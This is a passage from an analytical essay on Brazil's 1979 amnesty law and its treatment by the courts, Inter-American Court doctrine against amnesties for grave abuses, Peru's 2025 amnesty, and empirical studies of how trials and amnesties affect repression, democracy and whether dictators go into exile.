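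This protects the amnesty against later law, but it does not establish what people understood in 1979. On that question, the Bar Association pointed to Figueiredo's partial veto of the bill, which he justified on the grounds that the pardon should not reach every offence regardless of its nature or motive. The veto is weak evidence about torture, because it removed words from the passage on punished public servants. The definition itself is better evidence against the court's reading, since drafters who wanted to cover the state's agents could easily have said so. But few politicians in 1979 can have believed that a government of generals was proposing to leave its own officers open to trial. The historical evidence probably supports the majority's view of what the regime intended, but gives much less support to its view of what the opposition accepted.

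The third premise is that the 1985 constitutional amendment calling the Constituent Assembly repeated the amnesty for "political or connected crimes" over the same dates. The majority concluded that the amnesty, as part of the amendment that led to the new constitution, belonged to the new constitutional order from its origin and could not conflict with it.

That argument depends on the first one. The amendment repeated the word "connected" without defining it, so it protects torturers only if the 1979 law already did. The Congress that passed the amendment met under a civilian president, but some senators still held seats that the regime had filled in 1978. The Constituent Assembly's amnesty, in the transitional provisions of the 1988 constitution, benefits people whom the regime had punished for political reasons and does not mention connected crimes.

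The court added that only the legislature could revise the amnesty, but in practice this left the legislature little room. An ordinary repeal would not reopen old cases, because defendants could invoke the more lenient law, and it could not undo a clause that the court had just held to be part of the constitutional order. Argentina's Congress avoided the first obstacle by declaring its amnesties void from the start, but no majority in Brazil's Congress has tried this.

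### Prosecutions and the argument from continuing crimes

The Supreme Court's ruling is not yet final. The Bar Association filed a motion for clarification in August 2010, and the court had still not decided it in February 2026, according to *Nota Técnica n. 2/2026/PFDC* (2026), a legal opinion by the federal prosecution service (MPF). In November 2010 the Inter-American Court ruled in the *Gomes Lund* case that the amnesty had no legal effect on grave abuses. The left-wing party PSOL filed a second action, ADPF 320, in 2014, asking the Supreme Court to reconcile its decision with that judgment. That action was also pending in February 2026.

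Federal prosecutors have nonetheless brought 56 criminal cases against 79 agents for kidnapping, murder, sexual violence, hiding bodies and other crimes. The MPF counts 38 as suspended or stalled and 18 as over, because judges applied the amnesty or the limitation period or because the accused had died. Forty-four of the 79 agents are dead.

Judges stopped most cases because they are bound by the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling. If a case goes ahead, the defendant can petition a higher court for *habeas corpus* or complain directly to the Supreme Court that a lower judge has disobeyed the ruling. One trial court did convict a former São Paulo police officer over the kidnapping of Edgar de Aquino Duarte, an ex-marine missing since 1971. An appeal court acquitted the officer on the basis of the amnesty, according to Exame's *Dino vota por afastar Lei de Anistia* (2026).

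In February 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to decide the narrower question of whether the amnesty covers hiding a corpse when the concealment began before the law and continued after it. The question is listed as Theme 1,369, which means the court will answer it once, through two sample cases, for every court in the country. One sample case is Duarte's. The other comes from Araguaia, in the Amazon, where the army destroyed a communist guerrilla force in the early 1970s. About 70 people died, and searchers had found the remains of only two by 2023, according to O Povo. Prosecutors accuse an army officer, Lício Maciel, of ambushing and killing three opponents in 1973 and hiding their remains. They also charged Sebastião Curió with hiding bodies between 1974 and 1976, but he died in 2022.

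Dino, who is in charge of the theme, voted on 13 February 2026 to exclude such crimes from the amnesty. He reasoned that hiding a body is a continuing crime, like kidnapping, and lasts until someone finds the body. Anyone still committing either crime on 16 August 1979 was therefore acting after the period that Congress had forgiven. Otherwise, he wrote, the amnesty would give its beneficiaries a "credit" for future crimes. Some defenders of the amnesty reply that it forgives the event as a whole, including whatever followed from it. Dino answered that a continuing crime has no single event to forgive, because it goes on "minute by minute", as quoted in Brasil 247's *Moraes pede vista e julgamento da aplicação da Lei da Anistia*.

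Chilean judges applied the same doctrine to kidnapping, but Dino's vote is stronger where the charge is hiding a corpse, because that charge doesn't assume the victim is alive. Kidnapping is harder to argue in Brazil than it was in Chile because Law 6.683 itself let relatives have a missing activist declared absent, which created a legal presumption of death.

Dino said he was not proposing to revise ADPF 153, Brasil de Fato reported when the theme began. The measure-law premise supports his position, because a statute that settled one matter in 1979 and then had no further effect cannot have settled what happened in 1980. But leaving that ruling in place narrows the result. The murder charge against Maciel would stay closed, as would any case of torture whose victim survived or whose family recovered the body. Hiding a corpse carries at most three years in prison, and kidnapping with serious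 suffering at most eight.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes stopped the vote the same day by asking for more time. His 90 days ran out in May. The São Paulo state court (TJSP) still listed Theme 1,369 as undecided on the merits in April 2026, and the Supreme Court had apparently not resumed the vote by early December.

Moraes also has charge of Themes 1,374, 1,375 and 1,376, which could weaken the amnesty more. Their sample cases concern the disappearance of Rubens Paiva, a former congressman, Mário Alves, a journalist, and Helber Goulart, a militant, according to Congresso em Foco's *STF analisará se Lei da Anistia vale para o caso Rubens Paiva* (2025). According to MPMG's *Conexão Ceaf*, the question is whether the 1988 constitution preserved the amnesty for continuing crimes and for grave violations of human rights. A ruling that it did not do so for grave violations would contradict the third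 premise of the 2010 ruling and could reopen murder and torture cases. MPF argues that even these themes leave out some issues, such as closed cases that it regards as fraudulent.

### The coup convictions and Law 15.402

While the old cases were pending, the same court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro and several generals of plotting a new dictatorship. Bolsonaro had lost the 2022 election, and on 8 January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. In its main judgment, on 11 September 2025 (Correio Braziliense, 2025), the court found him guilty of leading the plot to stay in power. It sentenced him to 27 years and three months for crimes including an attempted coup, attempted violent abolition of democratic rule and membership of an armed criminal organisation. The generals Augusto Heleno, Walter Braga Netto and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira also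 received prison sentences.

The 2022 coup plotters had none of the bargaining strength of the generals of 1979. Their plot had failed, a civilian government was in office, and no amnesty covered their crimes. Federal prosecutors (the MPF) believe the plotters acted in a "vacuum" of impunity left by the 1979 amnesty. That is plausible but hard to show, since trials can also provoke mutinies, as they did in Argentina in 1987.

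Congress soon moved to shorten the sentences. It passed a bill in December 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva vetoed all of it, and on 30 April 2026 Congress overrode him by 318 votes to 144 in the lower house and 49 to 24 in the Senate. The result is Law 15.402, which Brazilians call the *Lei da Dosimetria*, or sentence-calculation law. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026) describes its main changes:

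- Judges may no longer add together the penalties for crimes against democracy that someone committed in the same context. They take the heaviest and raise it by between a sixth and a half. Sentences of eight and six years, for example, would give between nine years and four months and 12 years, where they now give 14.
- Someone who committed such crimes as part of a crowd gets a third to two thirds off, unless he led or financed the acts.
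- Many prisoners can move to a less strict regime after serving a sixth of the sentence.

Bolsonaro would not qualify for the sentence reduction for crimes committed in a crowd. Published estimates of his new sentence range from about 20 to 24 years. His allies calculate that his time in a closed prison would fall from five years and 11 months to three years and three months, according to Tarde's *Lei da Dosimetria*. Another 455 people convicted of serious crimes over the attacks could benefit, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *STF deve validar Lei da Dosimetria, que pode reduzir pena de Bolsonaro* (2026).

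Moraes suspended the law on 9 May 2026, the day after it took effect, when a woman serving time for the attacks asked for a shorter sentence. He reasoned that the court first had to decide the challenges from the Brazilian Press Association and the left-wing PSOL-Rede federation. The case now also includes two challenges from other left-wing parties. Bolsonaro's allies in Congress responded by threatening to revive a proposed constitutional amendment for a "broad, general and unrestricted" amnesty, according to Brasil 247's *Oposição ameaça retomar PEC da Anistia após suspensão da Lei da Dosimetria*. The phrase was originally a slogan of the people whom the dictatorship had jailed.

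The challengers object to the procedure in Congress as well as to the lighter punishments. The attorney general's office, which speaks for the federal government, agrees with much of this. The prosecutor-general found the procedural complaints implausible and stressed that Congress may set its own policy on punishment. Soares (2026), a criminal lawyer, takes a middle position in *Lei da dosimetria*. He thinks it reasonable to treat a coup and the abolition of democracy as one attack with one penalty. But he objects that Congress wrote the rule only for these two crimes and for defendants whose identities were already known, while an official who steals public money in several operations still faces the sum of the penalties.

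In 2010 the court had treated that feature as a reason to uphold the 1979 amnesty. Grau reasoned that judges should leave a measure-law alone because it settles the affairs of particular people at a particular moment. An amnesty wipes out liability, while Law 15.402 leaves the convictions standing, but the argument for upholding both laws is that clemency belongs to Congress.

The Supreme Court opened its online vote on the sentencing law on 4 December 2026 and was due to close it on 15 December. Diario de Pernambuco expected the justices to uphold the law, perhaps with criteria for distinguishing organisers from followers. Judges would then have to recalculate each sentence separately. Politics has affected at least the timetable. In October, Borges (2026) reported in *Ala do STF considera que Moraes deveria pautar dosimetria* that some justices wanted Moraes to schedule the case as a gesture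 to Bolsonaro's camp. Moraes scheduled it in November, two days after the heads of both houses of Congress asked him to.

### Why the amnesty survived

The usual explanation is that the generals controlled the transition. This accounts well for the amnesty's origin and first years, but less well for the Supreme Court's decision to uphold it in 2010. The generals wrote the amnesty while they still governed, kept it through the handover in 1985 and faced no opponent strong enough to refuse their terms. Former members of Brazil's National Truth Commission, cited by O Povo, call this a conservative transition that fitted old structures into the new democracy. By 2010, however, the army had been out of government for 25 years and the justices had no obvious coup to fear. In Chile, Pinochet also left on his own terms, with an amnesty decree he had not had to negotiate, but judges there stopped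 applying it.

The amnesty's survival is hard to attribute to judges left over from the dictatorship. The regime did interfere with the courts, and it forced three Supreme Court justices out in 1969. But by 2010, when the Court upheld the amnesty, civilian presidents had appointed all of its members, and the justice who wrote the leading opinion had been tortured. Chile again counts against this explanation, since its judges had served through the dictatorship and still found a way to avoid applying its amnesty decree. Habits of deference may have outlasted the judges who formed them, especially in the lower courts, but that is much harder to test than who sat on the Supreme Court.

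Weak pressure from victims' groups is a more likely reason the amnesty has survived. Brazil's truth commission counted 434 dead and disappeared, against roughly 3,000 in Chile, although Brazil has many times more people. The amnesty also split the movement that had demanded it, because it gave most campaigners what they wanted, the release of prisoners and the return of exiles. Families of the disappeared had to carry on with fewer allies, and the truth commission did not start work until 2012. The small number of victims cannot fully explain the weak pressure, though, because Uruguay had only around 200 disappeared and its campaigners forced two national votes on the Expiry Law.

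The amnesty's reciprocal wording has also helped it survive, though perhaps less than its defenders think. It lets them describe any trial of a torturer as a breach of a bargain from which the left also gained. But Argentina's 1983 amnesty was nominally reciprocal too and lasted three months, and Chile's decree freed some left-wing prisoners. Brazil also had the 1985 amendment, passed after the generals had left power, which gave the Supreme Court a constitutional text to rely on.

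The amendment and the 2010 ruling seem to be the most important reasons the amnesty has survived since then, because the ruling binds every lower court.

Chilean judges could try the continuing-crime argument case by case until their Supreme Court accepted it, but a Brazilian judge who tries it can expect a higher court to stop the case. Delay has also helped the amnesty survive. The Bar Association's motion has been pending since 2010, ADPF 320 since 2014 and Theme 1,369 since Moraes interrupted the vote. Only 35 of the 79 agents whom prosecutors charged are still alive.

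## International law against self-amnesties and the spread of trials

The judges and parliaments that undid amnesties in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay had growing support from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court, based in Costa Rica, hears cases against Latin American and Caribbean states that have accepted its jurisdiction under the 1969 American Convention on Human Rights. Between 2001 and 2018 it developed a doctrine that no amnesty for torture, extrajudicial killing or forced disappearance is valid, whoever grants it.

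### The Inter-American Court's argument

The Convention mentions amnesty only once, to let people under sentence of death apply for it, so the Court had to derive a prohibition from general articles. Article 1(1) obliges states to respect the rights in the treaty and ensure that people can exercise them. In 1988, in a case about a disappearance in Honduras, the Court interpreted this to include a duty to prevent, investigate and punish violations. Article 8(1) entitles everyone to a hearing before a judge, Article 25 entitles them to an effective remedy in court, and Article 2 obliges states to change domestic laws that obstruct these rights. An amnesty that ends a murder case before any inquiry breaches all four articles, because the state does not investigate, the family gets neither a hearing nor a remedy, and the amnesty law stays in force.

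The Court first applied this reasoning to an amnesty in *Barrios Altos v. Peru*, in March 2001. An army death squad had killed 15 people at a party in Lima in November 1991. In June 1995, soon after a judge began to investigate, Peru's Congress amnestied soldiers, police and civilians for human rights violations since 1980. Two weeks later, a second law forbade judges to review the amnesty and obliged them to apply it, according to la diaria's *El Estado peruano no cumple las sentencias de la Corte Interamericana*. The Court held that amnesties, limitation periods and similar obstacles are inadmissible if they are meant to prevent the investigation and punishment of grave violations, and that both laws lacked legal effect. Argentina's Congress had also declared an amnesty void, in 1983.

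This broad rule came from an uncontested case. President Alberto Fujimori, whose supporters had controlled Congress in 1995, had fled the country in November 2000. The new government accepted responsibility, so neither party had any reason to argue about the rule's limits.

*Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006) concerned a teacher and communist whom police shot days after the 1973 coup. Chile argued that its judges no longer applied the amnesty, Decree-Law 2191, but the Court held that keeping the decree in force was itself a breach of the Convention. It also held that national judges must test domestic laws against the Convention, as the Court interprets it, and refuse to apply those that conflict with it, a duty known as conventionality control. Less than three months later, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that the amnesty could not cover the Molco killings.

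*Almonacid* also changed the Court's ground for objecting to amnesties. In *Barrios Altos*, the Court had condemned self-amnesties, on the intuition that nobody should be able to pardon himself. It now held that an amnesty's purpose of leaving grave crimes unpunished matters more than who passed it or how. In *Gomes Lund v. Brazil* (2010), about the guerrillas who disappeared at Araguaia, it applied this to a law that Brazil defended as a political agreement. An amnesty for these crimes therefore carries no more legal weight when a regime negotiates it with its opponents than when a junta decrees it.

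In *Gelman v. Uruguay* (2011), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the rule to the Expiry Law, which Uruguayan voters had declined to overturn in 1989 and 2009. The case concerned María Claudia García, whom agents seized in Buenos Aires in 1976, when she was heavily pregnant. They took her to Uruguay, where she gave birth and then disappeared, and a Uruguayan family raised her daughter under a false identity. The Court held that the votes did not make the law legitimate under international law. A referendum is an act of the state, so it can put the state in breach of a treaty just as an act of parliament can. The Court also described human rights as an "impassable limit" on majority rule and extended conventionality control from judges to every public authority.

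Roberto Gargarella, an Argentine constitutional scholar, objects that the Court treated Uruguay's law much like Fujimori's, even though an elected parliament passed Uruguay's law and citizens let it stand after years of debate. He thinks such a law deserves more deference than a dictator's decree, and he doubts that respect for rights always requires prison. Defenders of the Court can reply that the families of the disappeared were a small minority, and that the majority was giving up the families' claims. This reply is convincing on the right to a hearing and to the truth, but weaker on punishment, because parliaments set penalties and presidents grant pardons in every democracy.

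The Court also overstated how widely others agreed with it. In *Gelman* it wrote that every high court in the region that had ruled on amnesties for grave violations had found them contrary to international obligations. But Brazil's Supreme Court had upheld the country's 1979 amnesty ten months earlier. *The Paradox of Punishing for a Democratic Future* (López and Dancy 2026) points out that, outside the region, South Africa's Constitutional Court upheld an amnesty in 1996 because it thought the transition to democracy required one.

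*Herzog v. Brazil* (2018) addressed the objection that reopening old cases punishes people retroactively. Army agents tortured the journalist Vladimir Herzog to death in São Paulo in October 1975 and presented his death as suicide. Brazil accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction only in 1998, so the judges could rule on the failure to prosecute since then but not on the killing. They held that international law already prohibited crimes against humanity in 1975, under a rule that no state may set aside, so no amnesty, limitation period or earlier decision to close the case could prevent a trial. Judges who believe that only a domestic statute can create a crime will not accept this reasoning. Brazil's Supreme Court has yet to reconcile its own ruling upholding the amnesty with either of the Inter-American Court's judgments against Brazil.

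### What the law leaves open

No treaty bans all amnesties. The Second Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) calls on governments to grant the "broadest possible amnesty" at the end of a civil war, though the International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as excluding war crimes. Other treaties restrict amnesties indirectly, for example by requiring states to punish genocide and to either extradite torture suspects or send their cases to prosecutors. A departing regime can therefore obtain a lawful amnesty for seizing power, banning parties or censoring newspapers.

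In 2013, experts convened by the University of Ulster published the Belfast Guidelines on Amnesty and Accountability, which treat unconditional amnesties that block investigation as illegitimate. The guidelines accept amnesties that require something of each beneficiary, such as disarming, telling the truth or contributing to reparations, and allow a state with thousands of suspects to prosecute selectively. Louise Mallinder, a legal scholar who helped to lead the project, has compiled a database of several hundred amnesties and found that governments kept passing them while trials were spreading. In her view, state practice is too mixed to support a general ban in customary law, which depends on what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

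South Africa granted amnesty only to applicants who fully disclosed a politically motivated crime, and it approved about 850 of some 7,100 applications. It is unclear whether such a scheme would satisfy the Inter-American Court, because the Court's rule bars amnesties that block punishment as well as those that block investigation. Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas was more cautious. It allowed amnesty for rebellion but not for the gravest crimes. People who fully confess to those crimes face five to eight years of restricted liberty outside prison. Diego García-Sayán, who presided over the Court in *Gelman*, had argued in a separate opinion in 2012 that a negotiated end to a war might justify lighter penalties of this kind.

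Sierra Leone shows how little protection a national amnesty can guarantee against international prosecution. The Lomé peace agreement of July 1999 gave a full pardon to Foday Sankoh, leader of the rebel Revolutionary United Front, and all other fighters. The United Nations representative added a handwritten reservation that the UN did not recognise the amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Fighting resumed, the rebels took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage in 2000, and the government asked the United Nations to set up a court.

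Two defendants argued before the Special Court for Sierra Leone that the Lomé amnesty protected them. Its appeal judges rejected the argument in March 2004. They held that the agreement was not a treaty between states and that one state's amnesty cannot stop an international court from trying international crimes. But they also found that international law did not yet generally forbid states to pass such amnesties, though a rule against them was developing. The court's statute left the amnesty intact for offences under Sierra Leone's own law. The amnesty therefore still bound Sierra Leone, but not other states or international courts.

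### Peru's amnesty of 2025

Peru, where the Court's doctrine began, has since passed two laws that conflict with it. Law 32107 of 2024 bars acts committed before 2002 from counting as crimes against humanity, so ordinary limitation periods apply. Law 32419, which President Dina Boluarte signed in August 2025, grants amnesty to soldiers, police and members of village self-defence committees for acts committed between 1980 and 2000, during the war against the Shining Path and the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement. It covers people without a final conviction and convicts over 70. Human rights groups estimated that the amnesty put 156 convictions and about 600 open cases at risk.

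Peru's amnesty law is not an exit guarantee, because Fujimori's government fell about 25 years ago, and it is hard to call it a self-amnesty, because an elected Congress passed it. Neither point would matter under *Gelman*. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court's president ordered Peru to halt the bill and, if it became law, not to apply it, but Boluarte signed it. Infobae's *El TC ya tomó una decisión sobre la ley de amnistía* (2026) reports that the law's defenders say cases have dragged on for decades and defendants have a right to trial within a reasonable time. Peru's ombudsman, whose office had supported the bill in committee, challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal in September 2025.

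The Tribunal's past rulings favour the challenge. In 2007 it held that the 1995 amnesties had been void from the start, a ruling that the Inter-American Court cited in *Gelman*. More recently, however, it ruled in favour of Law 32107, according to Infobae. *Peru Court Casts All Votes on Amnesty Law* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the last two of the seven magistrates voted on the amnesty on 2 December 2026, but that the Tribunal had not published the result. Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse, one of the seven, expected a ruling before the end of the year. He would not confirm rumours of four votes against the amnesty law and pointed out that striking it down takes five, according to La República's *Ley de Amnistía* (2026).

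A close vote could therefore leave the amnesty in force even if most of the magistrates consider it unconstitutional. Peruvian judges can refuse to apply a law they consider unconstitutional in a case before them, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the Cayara convictions. They lose that power once the Tribunal has confirmed the law, as Gutiérrez explains in La República's *Gustavo Gutiérrez Ticse anuncia que pronto se emitirá la sentencia* (2026). A judge would then have a domestic duty to apply the amnesty and, under conventionality control, an international duty not to. Gutiérrez concedes that in a similar conflict over Law 32107, some judges followed the Tribunal's ruling and others did not, which he attributes to the ruling's weak reasoning.

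### The justice cascade

Criminal trials of officials have spread far beyond the countries under the Inter-American Court. The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink called this the "justice cascade" in a 2011 book of that name. She argues that until the 1970s almost nobody expected officials to be tried for torturing or killing their own citizens. Greece tried its former military rulers in 1975, and Argentina tried its juntas in 1985. Each trial made the next easier to imagine, and the idea spread faster once enough governments had accepted it.

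Domestic courts hold most of these trials. Foreign courts can also hold them where their own law lets them judge crimes committed abroad. International tribunals try a small number of people, at first for the wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda and, since 2002, at the International Criminal Court. These courts influence one another. When an amnesty blocked their cases at home, families took them abroad, and foreign warrants then put pressure on judges at home. In several Latin American countries, victims or private organisations can also join a criminal case, so they do not have to wait for a prosecutor to act.

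The best-known example is the case of Augusto Pinochet, whom British police arrested in a London clinic on 16 October 1998. The Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón had asked for his arrest in a case that victims' lawyers had started in Spain two years earlier. Pinochet was a senator for life, with immunity in Chile. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by six to one that he had no immunity from extradition for torture. Several of the judges reasoned that the convention against torture defines it as a crime of officials, so immunity for official acts would defeat the treaty. But the court allowed only charges dating from after late 1988, when the convention had come to bind Britain, Spain and Chile, which removed most of the case. Britain's home secretary released him in March 2000 because of his health, and he died in 2006 without a conviction.

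Pinochet spent more than sixteen months in detention even though Chile had kept its promises to him. His protection was an arrangement with the Chilean state, and Spain was not a party to it. Since 1998, a ruler who accepts such a guarantee has had to consider where he can safely travel.

Trials have not simply replaced amnesties, however. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) covers 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. In 66 of them the new regime prosecuted at least one state agent for earlier abuses, and in 41 at least one amnesty protected such agents. Both happened in 28 transitions and neither in 32.

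### What trials and amnesties do to the countries that use them

The Inter-American Court assumes that impunity encourages further abuse, but critics fear that trials provoke it. Jack Snyder and Leslie Vinjamuri argued in 2003 that prosecutions which ignore the balance of power can cause more atrocities than they prevent, because armed men with something to lose will fight back. Researchers have tested both views statistically.

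Hun Joon Kim and Sikkink (2010) compared 100 countries that had gone through a transition. Countries that held human rights trials later had less torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment than those that did not, and trials in neighbouring countries also seemed to help. Kim and Sikkink think trials work both by making officials fear punishment and by changing what they consider acceptable. Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter (2010), using a different database, found no clear benefit from trials or amnesties alone. Human rights and democracy improved where countries combined the two, with or without a truth commission. They think this is because trials hold some people to account while amnesties reassure those who could wreck the new democracy.

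Sikkink, Olsen, Payne and Reiter worked together on the 2019 study, which used new data. Earlier work had mostly recorded only whether a country had trials or an amnesty, but Dancy and colleagues counted prosecutions, guilty verdicts and amnesties year by year. They compared each country with itself over time and measured two outcomes on scales from 0 to 8, with higher scores for better protection. One scale covered the violent abuses that Kim and Sikkink had studied, and the other covered civil and political rights such as free speech and voting.

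Ten prosecutions were associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in protection from violence, and ten guilty verdicts with a gain of about 0.6. Amnesties made no clear difference to violence, but each one was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points in civil and political rights. These effects are small compared with that of the outbreak of civil war, which lowered the score for protection from violence by about 1.4 points. The study also found little sign that trials and amnesties reinforce each other, although three of its co-authors had earlier concluded that they do. In the version of the model that tests for this, ten prosecutions were associated with a gain of about 0.7 points in a country without an amnesty, and each amnesty reduced that gain by about 0.1.

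Snyder and Vinjamuri's warning found little support. Prosecutions did not predict more mass killing of civilians the following year. Across all transitions they were associated with slightly less, though the result was only weakly significant. In countries that had experienced civil war, amnesties were associated with less killing, but the evidence was also weak. This leaves some room for the argument that peace may need an amnesty when the other side still has an army.

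Selection is a more serious problem for all these studies, because governments choose when to prosecute. A government is more likely to hold trials if its army is already weak, and a weak army is less able to commit abuses whether or not anyone stands trial. Dancy and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing cases with similar earlier rights records, types of transition, levels of judicial independence and numbers of prosecutions in the region. They also calculated that unmeasured factors would have to explain 450 percent more of the selection than the measured ones to eliminate the estimated effect of prosecutions. That is reassuring, but the study records the army's strength only indirectly, through the type of transition. It would be hard to tell from these data whether Argentina became safer because it tried its commanders or because defeat in war had weakened its army.

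The counting of amnesties and verdicts raises further doubts. Argentina passed eight amnesties between 1983 and 1990 because each left somebody dissatisfied, so a high count can mean that earlier promises failed. The totals are cumulative, so an amnesty that a court later struck down presumably still counts. A guilty verdict counts the same whether it leads to life in prison or, as often in Chile, to no prison at all. The monitors behind the repression scores have also become stricter over the decades and may give a worse score today for the same conduct. This would tend to hide improvement, so it probably does not explain the gains after trials.

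López and Dancy studied the effect of trials on democracy rather than repression, using a larger database of prosecutions and covering every country that began a democratic transition between 1970 and 2020. In 24 models, they estimated how the cumulative numbers of trials, trials of high-ranking officials and convictions affected each of eight measures of democracy. None of the three had a significant effect on judicial independence or on whether elections were free and fair. Trials also did not seem to make losing parties less willing to accept defeat.

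Political behaviour did change, in both directions. Trials were linked to greater participation in political associations, and convictions to more demonstrations for democracy. But both were also linked to deeper polarisation, and convictions to more activity by movements that want to overturn the political system. López and Dancy call this the "paradox of punishment", a term they take from the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Aziz Huq. At the usual significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests, and they found more than that. Their plots show the direction of each effect more clearly than its practical size.

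Their case study, Guatemala, shows how the backlash can work. In 2013 a court convicted the former ruler Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide, though a higher court soon overturned the verdict. Within weeks, opponents of the trial set up the Foundation Against Terrorism. Victims had benefited from a rule that lets private organisations join criminal cases, and the foundation used the same rule to pursue the judges and prosecutors responsible for the trial. After 2019, with prosecutors sympathetic to the foundation in office, these complaints put dozens of people in jail or exile. Yet corruption cases had also inspired the movement behind Bernardo Arévalo, who won the presidency in 2023 and took office despite prosecutors' attempts to stop him.

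López and Dancy acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether trials cause polarisation, since divided societies may be more likely to hold trials. They also did not include amnesties in their models, so the results cannot show whether an amnesty would have prevented the division. The field is small, and Sikkink or Dancy helped to write three of these four studies. The two also worked together on the database behind the most recent one, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

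All four studies also cover only countries where a transition took place. This limits what they can show about exit guarantees, because they leave out rulers who stay in power for fear of trial.

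## Does the threat of prosecution make dictators cling to power?

Critics of human rights trials say that dictators who see a former ruler in court will decide to stay in office. The argument has four premises:

- Rulers judge what awaits them from what has happened to other former rulers.
- They weigh the punishment they expect after leaving against the dangers of staying.
- They have the means to stay, at least for a while.
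- A believable promise of safety would lead some of them to leave.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Fear of prosecution cannot keep a ruler in power if his soldiers have deserted, and it does not explain why he stays if he would refuse to leave on any terms.

### What rulers learn from each other

Researchers cannot observe what a dictator expects to happen to him, so they have to assume that he learns from events. In *The Price of Justice* (2014), an early draft of his work on exile, the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric makes this assumption openly. He cites research on Kim Jong-il of North Korea, who concluded from the fall of rulers without nuclear weapons that he should never give up his own.

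Other rulers could learn from former Liberian president Charles Taylor that a promise of exile can also be broken. Taylor gave up power in 2003, during a civil war, in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said publicly that he would not hand Taylor to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then demanded that he hand Taylor over, and President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria did so. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A host gains little by sheltering a fallen ruler, so modest pressure can be enough to make it hand him over.

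### Exile before and after 1998

Exile used to solve much of the commitment problem, because a ruler who has left the country does not depend on his successors' promises. Idi Amin fled Uganda in 1979 as Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels approached the capital, and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. In 1986 Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti left for the French Riviera and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines for Hawaii. Foreign governments liked these arrangements too, because military intervention costs far more. *I'll Be Back?*, by Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch, calls a comfortable exile a "golden parachute".

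Krcmaric hypothesizes that Pinochet's arrest in London in October 1998 took this option away only from rulers responsible for mass killing. His 2014 draft covers the leaders of the world's states from 1960 to 2010, with one observation per leader per year. He calls a leader "culpable" from the year in which state agents under his rule began a sustained campaign that killed at least 1,000 noncombatants from a particular group, and the label stays until the leader leaves office. Ahmed Sékou Touré of Guinea, for example, counts as culpable from 1960 until 1984, although the killing ended in 1980.

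A logistic regression then estimates how culpability changes the odds that a leader goes into exile in a given year. It adjusts for the intensity of any armed conflict, attempts to remove the government by irregular means, whether the country is a democracy, and how closely it votes with the United States at the United Nations. Krcmaric estimated the model separately for the years before and after the arrest:

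| Period | Observations | Effect of culpability on exile (standard error) | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1997 | 5,257 | −0.07 (0.27) | No clear difference |
| 1998–2010 | 2,224 | −2.10 (0.85) | About eight times lower |

In the draft, the second result means that the yearly probability of exile is about seven times lower for culpable leaders. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018), the published article, gives a figure of about six times. Leaders without mass killings on their record fled about as often after 1998 as before, so the result does not reflect a general decline in exile.

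The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the later estimate runs from a 33 percent reduction in the odds of exile to a reduction of about 97.5 percent. In the model, a dictator had only about a one in 200 chance of fleeing in a quiet year, so the result probably depends on a handful of cases.

The timing of the change is better supported. Krcmaric estimated from the data the year in which the exile rate of culpable leaders changed most, and the result was 1997, the last full year before Pinochet's arrest. This makes the end of the Cold War a less likely cause, although his other check against it is weak. He found no effect of culpability between 1989 and 1997, but exile is so rare that nine years of data could easily fail to show one. Yearly data also cannot separate the effect of the arrest from that of the treaty creating the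 International Criminal Court (ICC), which governments adopted in July 1998. The draft discounts the treaty because it did not take effect until 2002 and gave the court no police.

If culpable leaders cannot flee safely, they should also fight longer. Krcmaric compared 268 conflicts between a government and a rebel group that began between 1960 and 1997 with 94 that began later. In the later period, a conflict with a culpable leader in power was about half as likely to end on any given day as one without. In the earlier period he found no significant difference. But the earlier estimate pointed in the same direction, and the gap between the two periods' estimates is only about 1.3 times its standard error, compared with about 2.3 for the same gap in the exile results. Culpable leaders probably fought longer wars after 1998, but it is much less clear that this was a change from the earlier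 period.

Michael Gilligan had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2006 formal model. In it, foreign states refuse asylum only to a leader so close to defeat that he would rather surrender to the ICC than be captured by his enemies. A leader who would otherwise fight on still gets asylum, so the court does not prolong anyone's rule. It also deters some atrocities, because the most desperate leaders lose a refuge they would have had without the court. Krcmaric replies that this works only if the host faces no penalty for sheltering a wanted man. When other governments can put pressure on it, as the United States did with Nigeria, a host cannot promise lasting protection even to a leader whom everybody wants to leave.

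### Dictators with and without a party or an army behind them

A dictator who cannot rely on exile may still be safe at home if his side keeps some power. The political scientists Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright raised this possibility in a September 2011 exchange on the political science blog the Monkey Cage. Kathryn Sikkink had just argued in the *New York Times* that prosecutions lead to fewer abuses later. Her evidence came from *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink 2010), which compared countries that had already gone through a transition.

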